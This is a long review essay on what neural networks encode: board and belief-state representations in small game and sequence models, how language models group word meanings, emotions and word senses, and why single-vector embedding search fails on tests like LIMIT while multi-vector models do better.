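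Vafa, Chang and colleagues claim that networks with better inductive-bias scores do better on such tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. Correlations recalculated from the published tables match the reported sizes for loss on the three tasks (0.46, 0.61 and 0.97), but they contradict the claim, because better combined scores go with higher loss across the ten networks. The largest correlation depends heavily on one outlier, the untrained RNN. The scores are therefore not good evidence of how useful a model will be on new tasks.

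In a further experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to output the whole board. Mamba models often got the board wrong, but the predicted board frequently had exactly the right legal moves. The researchers conclude that models often recover "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves. But a predicted board counts as wrong if even one of its 64 squares is wrong, and a random error on one square may leave the legal moves unchanged. The result therefore supports their conclusion only if the models' errors preserve the legal moves more often than random errors would.

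### Reading and editing the board inside the model

The evidence that models do represent the board comes mostly from Othello-GPT, a small transformer from 2023 that also learned only from sequences of moves. Probes trained on its hidden states predict what is on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured their accuracy again. A linear probe was right 98.6% of the time when it classified squares as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's disc. Accuracy was only 74.5% when the classes were black, white and empty.

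A baseline that tracked where players had placed discs but ignored every change of colour would get many squares right. The black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline. The probe for the player's own and the opponent's discs closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the hidden states record the changes of colour. They record each disc's colour relative to the player, which suits a model that predicts legal moves, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

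A probe that is 98.6% accurate per square still gets an average of almost one square wrong per board. If errors on different squares were independent, only about 41% of boards would be entirely correct.

The abstract of *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports a similar figure, up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but this is not the accuracy of a probe that reads the board. The paper's main comparison maps one model's hidden states onto another's, and the matched states have a cosine similarity of up to 97.2%. This suggests that different models learn similar codes, but the codes could also be similar if the models shared the same coarse grouping.

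Editing the hidden states gives stronger evidence that the model uses the board. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers changed a disc on the board encoded inside Othello-GPT, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its board and then computing the legal moves from it. Researchers often read the board before the final layer. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, reads it after the fifth of eight layers because accuracy is high there.

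### Belief states beyond the next token

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested directly whether transformers keep distinctions that the next token doesn't need. They generated text from processes with a few hidden states. A belief state is a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief state and the next token is x, the new one is

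η′ = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x)

T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the process emits x while moving from one hidden state to another. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so a model that forgot the first bit would still predict the second bit's probabilities perfectly. But it would then have to guess the third bit, which depends on both. An observer who starts without knowing where each group of three begins can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction.

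The researchers used linear regression to read the belief states from the transformer's hidden states. Distances between the model's codes closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31), so the model kept distinctions beyond those needed to predict the next token.

However, Shai and colleagues could not read these belief states well from any single layer, including the final one. They needed the hidden states of all layers together. Using all layers makes a good fit easier because the regression has more inputs, but a second process supports their explanation. In that process, different belief states lead to different next-token predictions, and the belief states stayed readable in the final layer.

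Later work studied how models compute and use these beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that attention only approximates the formula above, because it processes positions in parallel instead of one after another, and that its deviations from the formula are predictable. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tested whether models use their belief states, which Shai and colleagues had not done. It studied processes that influence each other and found that replacing one belief inside a transformer steered its predictions.

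### Why the results need not conflict

A probe trained on plenty of labelled examples shows whether a distinction can be read from the hidden states. An edit shows whether the model uses that distinction to choose its next move. The inductive bias probe shows which distinctions the model relies on when it learns a new task from few examples. A model can encode the board and use it to find legal moves but still generalise from a coarser representation when it learns a new task.

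Shai and colleagues' results suggest an explanation. If the last layers drop information that isn't needed to predict the next move, a new task built on those layers starts with a coarse representation. With more examples, fine-tuning can change the network so that more information about the board reaches the output, which would fit the rise in D-IB at 500 examples. One could test this explanation by building the new task on a middle layer. If it is right, the model should be better at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves.

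This explanation accounts for only part of the Othello result. The last layers have to separate boards with different legal moves, but the transformer often gave those boards the same prediction too. With 100 examples, it may have relied on a cruder feature, such as the number of moves played.

A change in training might preserve more information about the board position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict both the next token and its own next hidden state. The aim is a hidden state that can be used to predict the rest of the sequence as accurately as the full history can.

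### From small game models to large language models

Random Othello games are an extreme case because every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction depends only on which moves are legal. Predicting a strong player's moves takes more knowledge of the board. In ordinary text, almost any word can come next, and contexts differ mainly in how likely each word is. Two contexts rarely have exactly the same best prediction, so the pressure to group them is probably weaker.

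It doesn't disappear, though. After "Anna put the keys in the blue drawer and went to make some", the next word is probably "coffee" or "tea", whatever the colour of the drawer. The colour matters only if a later sentence depends on it. The model can then use attention to look it up, as long as the states at the earlier positions still contain it.

The theory of Zhao, Behnia and colleagues is also harder to apply to long texts, because it compares contexts by all the tokens that follow them in training. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that a long context almost never occurs twice, so the model usually sees only one continuation. They trained small transformers on 800 descriptions of coloured shapes, each with a single correct label such as "red circle". Early in training, the codes for red circles and red squares were similar. After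 up to 10,000 passes through the data, the larger models moved towards codes that reflected only the label, though the similarities often stayed visible in earlier layers. Large language models see most of their training text far fewer times, so they may never reach the stage where codes reflect only the label.

Shai and colleagues also studied only small processes, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For board games or natural language, they expect that a full belief state would need more numbers than a model's hidden state has. The model would have to compress it, and their experiments don't show which distinctions it would drop.

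What a small model learns can also depend on details of its design. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the tokenizer, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places. They then used continuous coordinates and varied how many earlier positions the model received. When it received two, a linear probe could recover the force from the model almost perfectly. When it received 100, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely, and the model made better long-range predictions.

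Some of this work involved large language models. Yuan and Søgaard trained several on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full set of synthetic games, the models' preferred moves were legal more than 99.9% of the time, but legal play alone doesn't show whether a model distinguishes boards with the same legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a small test on orbits instead. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2025, a planet's positions at 450 times in each of five solar systems. They also gave the strength of the force at ten of those times, but didn't say what those ten numbers measured. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so this suggests they didn't connect it with the unlabelled numbers. The researchers didn't run the full inductive bias probe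 because they couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models and repeating the test on many datasets would have been expensive.

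## Word meanings and emotions at coarse and fine grain

For words and emotions, researchers compare a model with labels that people chose, which can be coarse or fine, whereas the rules of a board game determine which positions differ. Recent studies report that language models keep broad categories, such as birds or negative feelings, but blur the distinctions within them. The evidence for the broad categories is good, but the evidence that models lose the finer distinctions is weaker, partly because some of the methods mainly detect large differences and partly because human experts often disagree about the fine labels too.

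### Robins, penguins and word vectors

Robins and penguins are both birds, but people consider robins more typical. Shani and colleagues compared language models with three classic psychology studies of typicality, published between 1973 and 1978, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

They took vectors for these items from more than 40 models. Some were context-free input embeddings, and others were hidden states recorded while the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then sorted the vectors with k-means into as many groups as there were human categories. K-means places one centre per group among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

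Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measured how well the groups matched the human categories, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. At each model's best layer, AMI averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The result for input embeddings is less certain because the paper's text gives an average of about 0.45, but its table of input-embedding scores has none above 0.29, and most of the scores for Llama models are below 0.05.

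To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with the human ratings. These are some of the correlations for the 552 items in the 1975 study:

| Model | Input embeddings | Layer that best matches the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | (has no layers) |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
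| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Typicality correlated most strongly with how close the vectors were in Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. The correlation was weak in most of the larger models.

Even so, the vectors may still encode typicality. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a difference confined to a few directions barely affects it. A probe trained on some of the ratings might be able to predict the others.

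The input embeddings of large models are also unlikely to show fine distinctions. If a Llama model's embeddings hardly separate birds from furniture, they are unlikely to be useful for ranking birds. Llama's tokenizer splits the average item into 2.2 tokens, and Shani and colleagues averaged the token vectors, which may reveal little about the whole word. But they found no link between token counts and their results, so splitting is probably not the main cause.

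Hidden states can combine the pieces, but the test sentence gave the models almost no context. In "This is a bat," the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Shani and colleagues also chose the layer that best matched the categories, and another layer might reflect typicality better.

### The cost of grouping four birds

Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress meanings more aggressively than people do. They base this on a cost that, like rate-distortion theory, adds the size of a code to the error it causes:

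cost = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group)

Here X is the item and C is its group, so I(X; C) is the number of bits the group reveals about the item. They set β to 1, and a lower cost is better.

Suppose a model describes each bird with a single number: 1 for the robin, 2 for the sparrow, 6 for the penguin and 7 for the ostrich.

| Grouping | Bits | Average squared distance | Cost |
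|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Robin with sparrow, penguin with ostrich | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each bird on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robin with penguin, sparrow with ostrich | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |

With all four birds in one group, the centre is 4 and the squared distances are 9, 4, 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Knowing the group doesn't narrow down which bird it is, so this grouping uses no bits. Splitting the birds into two compact pairs uses one bit and removes almost all of the distance, which gives the lowest total of bits and distance.

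Someone interested in diet might choose the last grouping, because robins and penguins eat mostly animals while sparrows and ostriches eat mostly plants. The grouping is sensible, but it scores worse than leaving the birds ungrouped because the model's numbers don't reflect diet.

The comparison between models and people has the same problem. Shani and colleagues measured distances within the human categories using the models' own vectors. K-means forms groups to keep those distances small, so it was almost bound to score better than the human categories, and it did for every number of groups they tried. The result shows that human categories are not the most compact groups in the models' vectors. Showing that models discard more than people do would also require a measure of how similar people consider the items.

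The grouping with the lowest loss also depends on the scale of the vectors. If all four numbers in the example were ten times smaller, putting the birds in a single group would give a loss of 0.065, lower than the loss of about 1 for the two compact pairs.

A low cost doesn't seem to make a model better or worse in general. Across 13 models trained to follow instructions, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between the cost and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20). Gemma-2-9B had both the highest cost and the best MMLU score. The researchers suggest that human categories have a higher cost because these categories support flexible reasoning, but they base this on earlier work and did not test it. Whether compact groups help depends on the task. A program that counts birds can treat robins and penguins alike, but a program that guesses which bird is singing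 in a tree needs to distinguish them.

### Twenty-eight emotions and two clusters

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, asked the same question about emotions. They tested seven open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 English comments from Reddit. Annotators had given each comment one of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). The labels fall into seven broader families and four kinds of sentiment: positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

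When asked for one emotion word without a list to choose from, the models matched the annotators' label at most 16.1% of the time. Between 19% and 49% of the answers fitted none of the 28 labels. For a comment labelled "love", for instance, the smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State". When given the list, the best model matched the annotators' label 26.5% of the time.

The table gives the ranges for the six larger models. The F1 scores are averages that weight every label equally. The last column is for linear probes trained on the models' hidden states.

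| Labels offered | Accuracy of answers | F1 of answers | F1 of probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 21–27% | 0.21–0.29 | 0.36–0.40 |
| 7 families | 36–44% | 0.33–0.37 | 0.51–0.56 |
| 4 sentiments | 46–50% | 0.35–0.43 | 0.62–0.65 |

The accuracy figures make the models look worse than they are. Annotators labelled 12,823 of the comments "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 35% of the time, more often than any of the models on the 28 labels. But its F1 would be only about 0.02, far below the models' scores. A model with 26.5% accuracy must have mislabelled at least about a quarter of the neutral comments. Part of the failure is therefore in judging whether a comment is emotional at all, rather than in telling similar emotions apart.

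The probes did better than the models' own answers, so the hidden states contain information about the labels that the answers don't reflect. But some of the gap may be due to training, because the probes had learned how these annotators apply the labels from thousands of labelled comments, while the models had only the list of label names.

Iyer and colleagues then grouped the hidden states with k-means, without using the labels, and varied the number of groups from 2 to 35. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. In all seven models, two groups gave the highest score. These groups largely separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%.

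A silhouette score shows the largest gap in the data, but there can be smaller gaps too. The two compact pairs of birds have a silhouette score of 0.80. Splitting one pair lowers the score to 0.39, even though all four birds still have different numbers. Iyer and colleagues similarly note that the 28 emotions in their result have a much richer structure in addition to the split into two groups, because the emotions' average vectors spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions.

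They nevertheless describe the models' representations as "overcompressed" relative to the 28 labels, because related emotions tend to share a group. When they set the number of groups to 28, two comments with the same label landed in the same group 14% to 18% of the time. Comments with different labels from the same family did so 5% to 6% of the time, and comments with labels from different families about 3% of the time. Fear and nervousness were one of the three most strongly linked pairs in every model. The pattern was weaker with another clustering method, and some labels are rare, with only 85 comments labeled "nervousness" and 39 labeled "grief".

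Iyer and colleagues trained their probes on all the labels at once and did not test close pairs separately, so their results don't show whether a model can tell fear from nervousness. Probe scores are also hard to compare across grains, because finer labels give a probe more options and fewer examples of each. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, studied a model that starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps. At the end, probes identified a missing word's broad semantic category 62% of the time but the exact word only 16%. But a third of the test words never appeared in the probe's training data, so Lu draws conclusions only from the order of the scores, not the size of the gap.

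People may confuse the same emotions. The researchers who created the 28 labels found that human judgements also form broad sentiment groups, and that annotators had relatively low agreement on nervousness. Iyer and colleagues therefore say their results show a mismatch with the labels, not with human psychology. They kept only comments with a single agreed label, so they couldn't check whether annotators confused the same pairs as the models.

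### Word senses that experts can't agree on

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested whether models can pick a word's intended sense in a sentence from those listed in WordNet, a large dictionary database. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 95.6% of the time. So although input embeddings merge a word's senses, models can usually separate them in context.

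Philippov and colleagues looked for errors in the answer key by selecting 363 of the 4,917 test items on which most runs of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the official label. Three professional lexicographers reviewed these items independently, and all three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of them. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and rescored the same answers, all three agreed on 63.1% of the items.

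They kept the 307 items on which at least two reviewers agreed and used the majority answer as the correct one. The table shows average agreement between pairs of judges on these items, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

| Who is compared | Fine senses | Merged senses |
|---|---|---|
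| Expert with expert | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Expert with model | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Model with model | 0.79 | 0.93 |

At fine grain, the models agreed with the experts significantly less than the experts agreed with one another. When senses were merged, the difference was no longer detectable, and the models' accuracy on these items rose from 65–68% to about 87%.

Merging senses cannot lower such a score, because two answers that match at fine grain still match after merging. To see how much of the gain was automatic, Philippov and colleagues merged the senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. Random merging raised the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, and the real merging raised it by 19 to 22. The real groups therefore contain the senses that experts and models confuse.

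Most of the researchers work for Glite, a company that uses these merged senses in its language-learning dictionary, so they repeated the analysis with three public sets of merged senses. Accuracy then reached only 78% to 81%, but the difference between expert-expert and expert-model agreement was again not significant. The selection of items matters more for interpreting these numbers, because they cover only the 7% of the test that models had disputed and don't describe ordinary text.

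If the researchers had trusted the original labels, they would have counted many correct answers as errors. The lexicographers changed 211 labels, and with the new labels GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. GPT-5.5 had helped select the items, which was likely to favour it, but Claude Fable 5, which had not helped, gained 177 and lost 17.

For some items, no answer on the list was right. One sentence expresses a wish that political leaders were "mute", meaning silent by choice, but the only sense in WordNet is being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. In other cases, the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to choose between senses, so no representation of it could preserve the distinction. For example, WordNet separates saying something aloud from stating an opinion, and the experts disagreed about "says" in a news article quoting a scientist, because the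 text doesn't show whether he spoke or wrote.

The labels don't explain everything, because a gap of 0.05 between the models and the experts remains at fine grain. The models also agreed with one another far more than with any expert, which suggests that they share some mistakes. For the phrase "negotiation text", all three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three experts chose the activity of negotiating. A researcher who used one model to check another would have missed this error.

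Models do not always do worse at fine grain. Zhao and Forbus (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, had a rule-based program write out every possible meaning of a word in plain English and asked Phi-4, a 14.7-billion-parameter model, to choose one. For "The traffic light turned yellow", the options included the light turning and the light becoming something. Phi-4 identified the broad type of event for 96 of 114 words, and the exact meaning for 94 of those 96. A baseline that picked at random within the correct broad type was right about 29% of the time. Spelling out the options may have helped, but the test was small and one author wrote the answer key alone.

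Zhao and Forbus call WordNet's senses coarse, while Philippov and colleagues consider them too fine. Both descriptions make sense for their purposes. Philippov and colleagues want distinctions that language learners can use and experts can apply consistently. Zhao and Forbus want a program to reason about what a sentence describes, which may require distinguishing skiing from snowboarding. Both are ways of moving, but they require different equipment.

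## Search systems that store one vector per document

Search engines and AI assistants often find documents by comparing vectors instead of words. The system computes one vector for each document in advance, so that vector has to serve every later question about the document. In 2025, researchers proved that vectors of a given length can't produce every possible set of search results, and they built a simple test that the best embedding models failed. Later work shows that the proof doesn't explain the failure, because a vector of five exact numbers per document would be enough to pass the test. The models' training and the narrow margins by which right documents outscore wrong ones explain more of the failure.

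### How embedding search ranks documents

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector. A search system embeds every document in its collection and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, computes the inner product of its vector with each document's vector, and returns the documents with the largest inner products. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so (2, −1) and (1, 0) give 2 · 1 + (−1) · 0 = 2. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine similarity. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes this kind of search as the backbone of many applications that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents found by a search.

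Suppose a collection has four documents, each with a vector of two numbers. These are their scores for four queries:

| Query | A (1, 0) | B (0, 1) | C (−1, −1) | D (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

D always scores 0. For any query (a, b), the other three documents score a, b and −a − b, which add up to zero. Either all three scores are zero and D ties with them, or at least one is positive and higher than D's. D can therefore never be the sole best match, even though its vector differs from all the others, because that vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three.

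Moving D so that the four documents sit at the north, east, south and west points of a circle lets each come first, but it creates a different gap. In the original arrangement, every pair could take the top two places. Now north and south can't, because any query that raises the score of one lowers the score of the other by the same amount. By Radon's theorem, any arrangement of four points in a plane leaves at least one set of documents that no query can rank above the rest. With three numbers per document, the four documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where some query can rank any chosen set above the rest.

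### Sign rank

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connect this problem to sign rank, a known quantity in mathematics. They use a relevance matrix with a row for each query and a column for each document. Each entry is 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 if it is not. Replacing every 1 with a plus and every 0 with a minus gives a pattern of signs, and the sign rank is the smallest rank of any matrix of real numbers with that pattern. The rank of a score matrix is the smallest number of dimensions in which query and document vectors can produce those scores.

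Take three documents and three queries, each with one relevant document:

| Query | Signs needed | Scores of A, B and C above |
|---|---|---|
| First | + − − | 2, −1, −1 |
| Second | − + − | −1, 2, −1 |
| Third | − − + | −1, −1, 2 |

The scores have the right signs. Each row adds up to zero, so the first two columns determine the third, and the rank is 2. A matrix of rank 1 can't have these signs because its rows are all multiples of one another, so any two rows would have either the same signs or opposite ones. The sign rank is therefore 2.

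Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign rank or one less. It can be one less because each query may have its own cut-off between relevant and irrelevant scores. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any vector length there are sets of queries that no embedding model with vectors of that length can answer correctly. Like the argument from counting codes, the proof doesn't identify these queries or show whether anyone will ask them.

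### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to find out whether simple questions could cause failures. It has 50,000 invented profiles, each listing just under 50 things a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two profiles match each query. The matching profiles all come from the same 46 people, who can be paired in 1,035 ways, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only these 46 profiles.

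The table gives recall, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the top results.

| System | Profiles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-vector models | 50,000 | under 20% in the top 100 |
| Best single-vector models | 46 | under 60% in the top two |
| Multi-vector model | 50,000 | far better than single-vector models, but far from perfect |
| BM25 keyword search | 50,000 | close to perfect |
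| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all profiles and queries at once | 46 | all queries correct |

BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In effect, it also uses one vector per document, but with a dimension for every word in the vocabulary. BM25 depends on exact wording, so replacing the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut its score by more than 89%. The same change cut the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, by 39%.

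The embedding models did better with longer vectors, and Weller and colleagues conclude that vector length limits them. But another of their experiments suggests that length isn't the main limit here. They ignored the text and let an optimiser place the query and document vectors wherever they best fitted the correct answers. Twelve numbers per vector were enough for the 46 profiles. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 numbers would be enough for every pair among about 4 million documents. The embedding models they tested use 1,024 to 4,096 numbers and failed with the 46 profiles. They accept that this points to other weaknesses in the models.

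### Why five numbers are enough in theory

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, make a stronger objection. An earlier theorem shows that if each query has at most k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. LIMIT has two relevant profiles per query, so five dimensions are enough.

A short construction shows why. Number the documents and give document t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). Suppose documents 3 and 7 are relevant to a query. The aim is a score of

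½ − (t − 3)² · (t − 7)²

Multiplying this out gives a polynomial with five coefficients, which form the query's vector. Documents 3 and 7 score ½. Every other document scores at most −½, because both squares are at least 1. With k relevant documents, the polynomial has 2k + 1 coefficients.

This works for a collection of any size, but only with exact arithmetic. For document 50,000, the last entry in the vector is about 6 × 10¹⁸, while the scores of a right and a wrong document may differ by only 1. 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits, so rounding can erase that difference.

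Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, measure how well separated the scores are. They scale all vectors to length 1 and define the margin m as the largest number for which every relevant document scores at least m and every irrelevant one at most −m. For n documents in 2k + 1 dimensions, they can guarantee only that

m > (2n)^(−2k) · (2k)^(−1/4)

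With k = 2, this is about 10⁻⁸ for 46 documents and 7 × 10⁻²¹ for 50,000. Better arrangements may exist, but the theorem that five dimensions are enough does not guarantee them.

More dimensions allow a much larger margin. If every possible set of k documents has its own query, the best margin in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), which is about 0.35 for two relevant documents and 0.05 for a hundred. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k · log n, where n is the number of documents, is enough to get close to that margin. Going from 50,000 documents to 50 billion multiplies that number by only about 2.3. They present this as a reason vectors of about a thousand numbers can work for huge collections.

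A bound from Weller and colleagues gives the minimum number of dimensions d for a given margin:

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For 50,000 documents and the best possible margin, the bound gives:

| Relevant documents per query | Best margin | Dimensions needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 236 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | about 1,180 |

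The number of dimensions in the vectors can become a limit when queries have hundreds or thousands of relevant documents and any combination of documents might be the right answer. LIMIT is far from that point, and a real collection needs only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

### How training and crowded documents affect search

The loss used to optimise the vectors also matters. In their experiment without text, Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, the multiple-choice loss that is also used to train CLIP. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the loss from SigLIP, which treats each query-document pair as a separate match-or-no-match decision. The optimiser then needed close to the theoretical five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The estimate of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions is therefore specific to one training method, not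 a geometric limit.

The task is harder for a real embedding model, because it must compute a good vector from the text alone, for queries it has never received. Weller and colleagues tested whether LIMIT is difficult only because its long lists of likes are unusual. When they trained a model on similar profiles with different items, its recall in the top ten rose from near zero to at most 2.8%, so they concluded that unfamiliar text was not the problem. S and colleagues instead trained on one part of LIMIT and tested on the rest. Recall in the top ten rose from about 1% to 40%, and they concluded that unfamiliar text was a major cause of the difficulty.

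The difference may come from how the data was split. A random split could leave the same 46 profiles relevant in both parts. A model that had learned only to rank those 46 above the other 49,954 would place any given one of them in the top ten 22% of the time by chance. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning these particular profiles. The training also reduced the model's recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard search test, by more than 40%.

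Long lists also weaken each item's effect on the score, which S and colleagues study with a simplified model. In the model, every item has its own random vector of length 1, and a profile's vector is the sum of its 48 item vectors, scaled back to length 1. A query for one item then scores about 1/√48, or 0.14, against a profile that contains the item and about 0 against any other. With 1,024 dimensions, both scores vary at random by about 0.03, so a given wrong profile has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of outscoring a given right one. That hardly matters among 46 profiles, but among 50,000 an average of 27 wrong profiles would rank above each right one.

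Researchers call this effect "drowning in documents". S and colleagues also observed it with ordinary text. When they added a million unrelated passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, recall in the top ten results fell by roughly 20% for single-vector search.

Even so, the simplified model would put about 96% of the right profiles in the top 100, compared with under 20% for the real models. Vectors of 1,024 numbers can therefore support much better results on LIMIT. The trained models don't seem to give each item its own direction, probably because few texts in their training data list dozens of unrelated things.

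### Several vectors per document

ColBERT, introduced in 2020, keeps a vector for every token of the document and the query. For each query vector q, the system finds the best-matching document vector x, then averages these best scores:

score(Q, X) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q max_x ⟨q, x⟩

Here Q is the query's set of vectors, X is the document's set, and |Q| is the number of vectors in Q. In the simplified model of LIMIT, the vector for "quokkas" has an exact copy in a matching profile, so it scores 1, and the profile's other likes no longer lower that score. In any other profile, the best of 48 chance matches scores about 0.07.

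S and colleagues found a similar advantage in real models. Training on LIMIT raised multi-vector recall in the top ten from 40% to 98% and lowered performance on MS MARCO by only about 1%. When they limited the items to single-token nouns with clearly different meanings, multi-vector recall in the top two rose from 27% to 96% without further training. Single-vector recall in the top ten rose only from about 1% to 3%.

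*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proves that a single vector can't always reproduce the scores produced by separate vectors, even if it is as long as all of them combined. For documents with up to m vectors each, a single vector in some cases needs at least (ε²m)^(c/ε) dimensions to approximate every score to within ε, where c is a constant. The required length grows very quickly as the permitted error shrinks.

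But a search system only has to put the documents in the right order. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) show in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that fairly short single vectors can rank the documents correctly in Jayaram's own example, even though they can't reproduce the scores. They also prove an exponential gap for ranking, using queries with m conditions. A document must meet every condition, and it can meet each one in any of 4m² ways. To rank documents correctly for these queries, single vectors must grow exponentially in length with m, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only in proportion to m⁶.

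A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a shopper wants a jacket that is black or brown and made of denim or linen.

| Product | Matching values | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Black and brown polyester jacket | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Black denim jacket | 2 | 2 of 2 |

A code that adds up matches gives both jackets the same score. The multi-vector score can use one query vector per condition and count only the best match for each, so a second colour can't make up for the wrong material. The theorem shows that as the number of conditions grows, single vectors need exponentially many dimensions to avoid this confusion.

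The proof uses an impractical construction. It gives each document 4 · 17⁶ · m³ vectors, where m is the number of conditions, or about 772 million vectors for two conditions. Its collection also contains every possible document. Experiments are needed to show whether the gap matters in practice.

### Combined conditions and negation

Agarwal and colleagues ran such experiments on ANDOR, a test they built from 50,000 invented product descriptions. Each query names seven to nine requirements, such as colour, material and fit, and accepts several values for each. Exactly two products satisfy every requirement, and most of the others fail only one to three requirements of some query. The table shows the percentage by which multi-vector recall exceeded single-vector recall, so 100% means twice the recall. ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, and Jina v4 can produce either one vector or several.

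| Comparison | Advantage in the top two | Advantage in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernColBERT over Cohere v4, no extra training | 81% | 87% |
| ModernColBERT over OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, no extra training | 1,662% | 1,025% |
| ModernColBERT over Qwen3, both trained on ANDOR | 99% | 56% |
| Jina v4 with many vectors over Jina v4 with one, both trained on ANDOR | 105% | 62% |

Agarwal and colleagues consider the Jina comparison their strongest evidence for a gap in what the representations can express, because the two kinds of output share a model and training. But the outputs differ in size: Jina's single vector has 2,048 numbers, while its other output has 128 per token, or 19,200 for a 150-token description. The researchers also acknowledge that five dimensions would in principle be enough, since each query has two relevant products. ANDOR is therefore good evidence that current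 models learn to handle combined conditions better with a vector per token, but weaker evidence that a single vector of ordinary length couldn't represent them.

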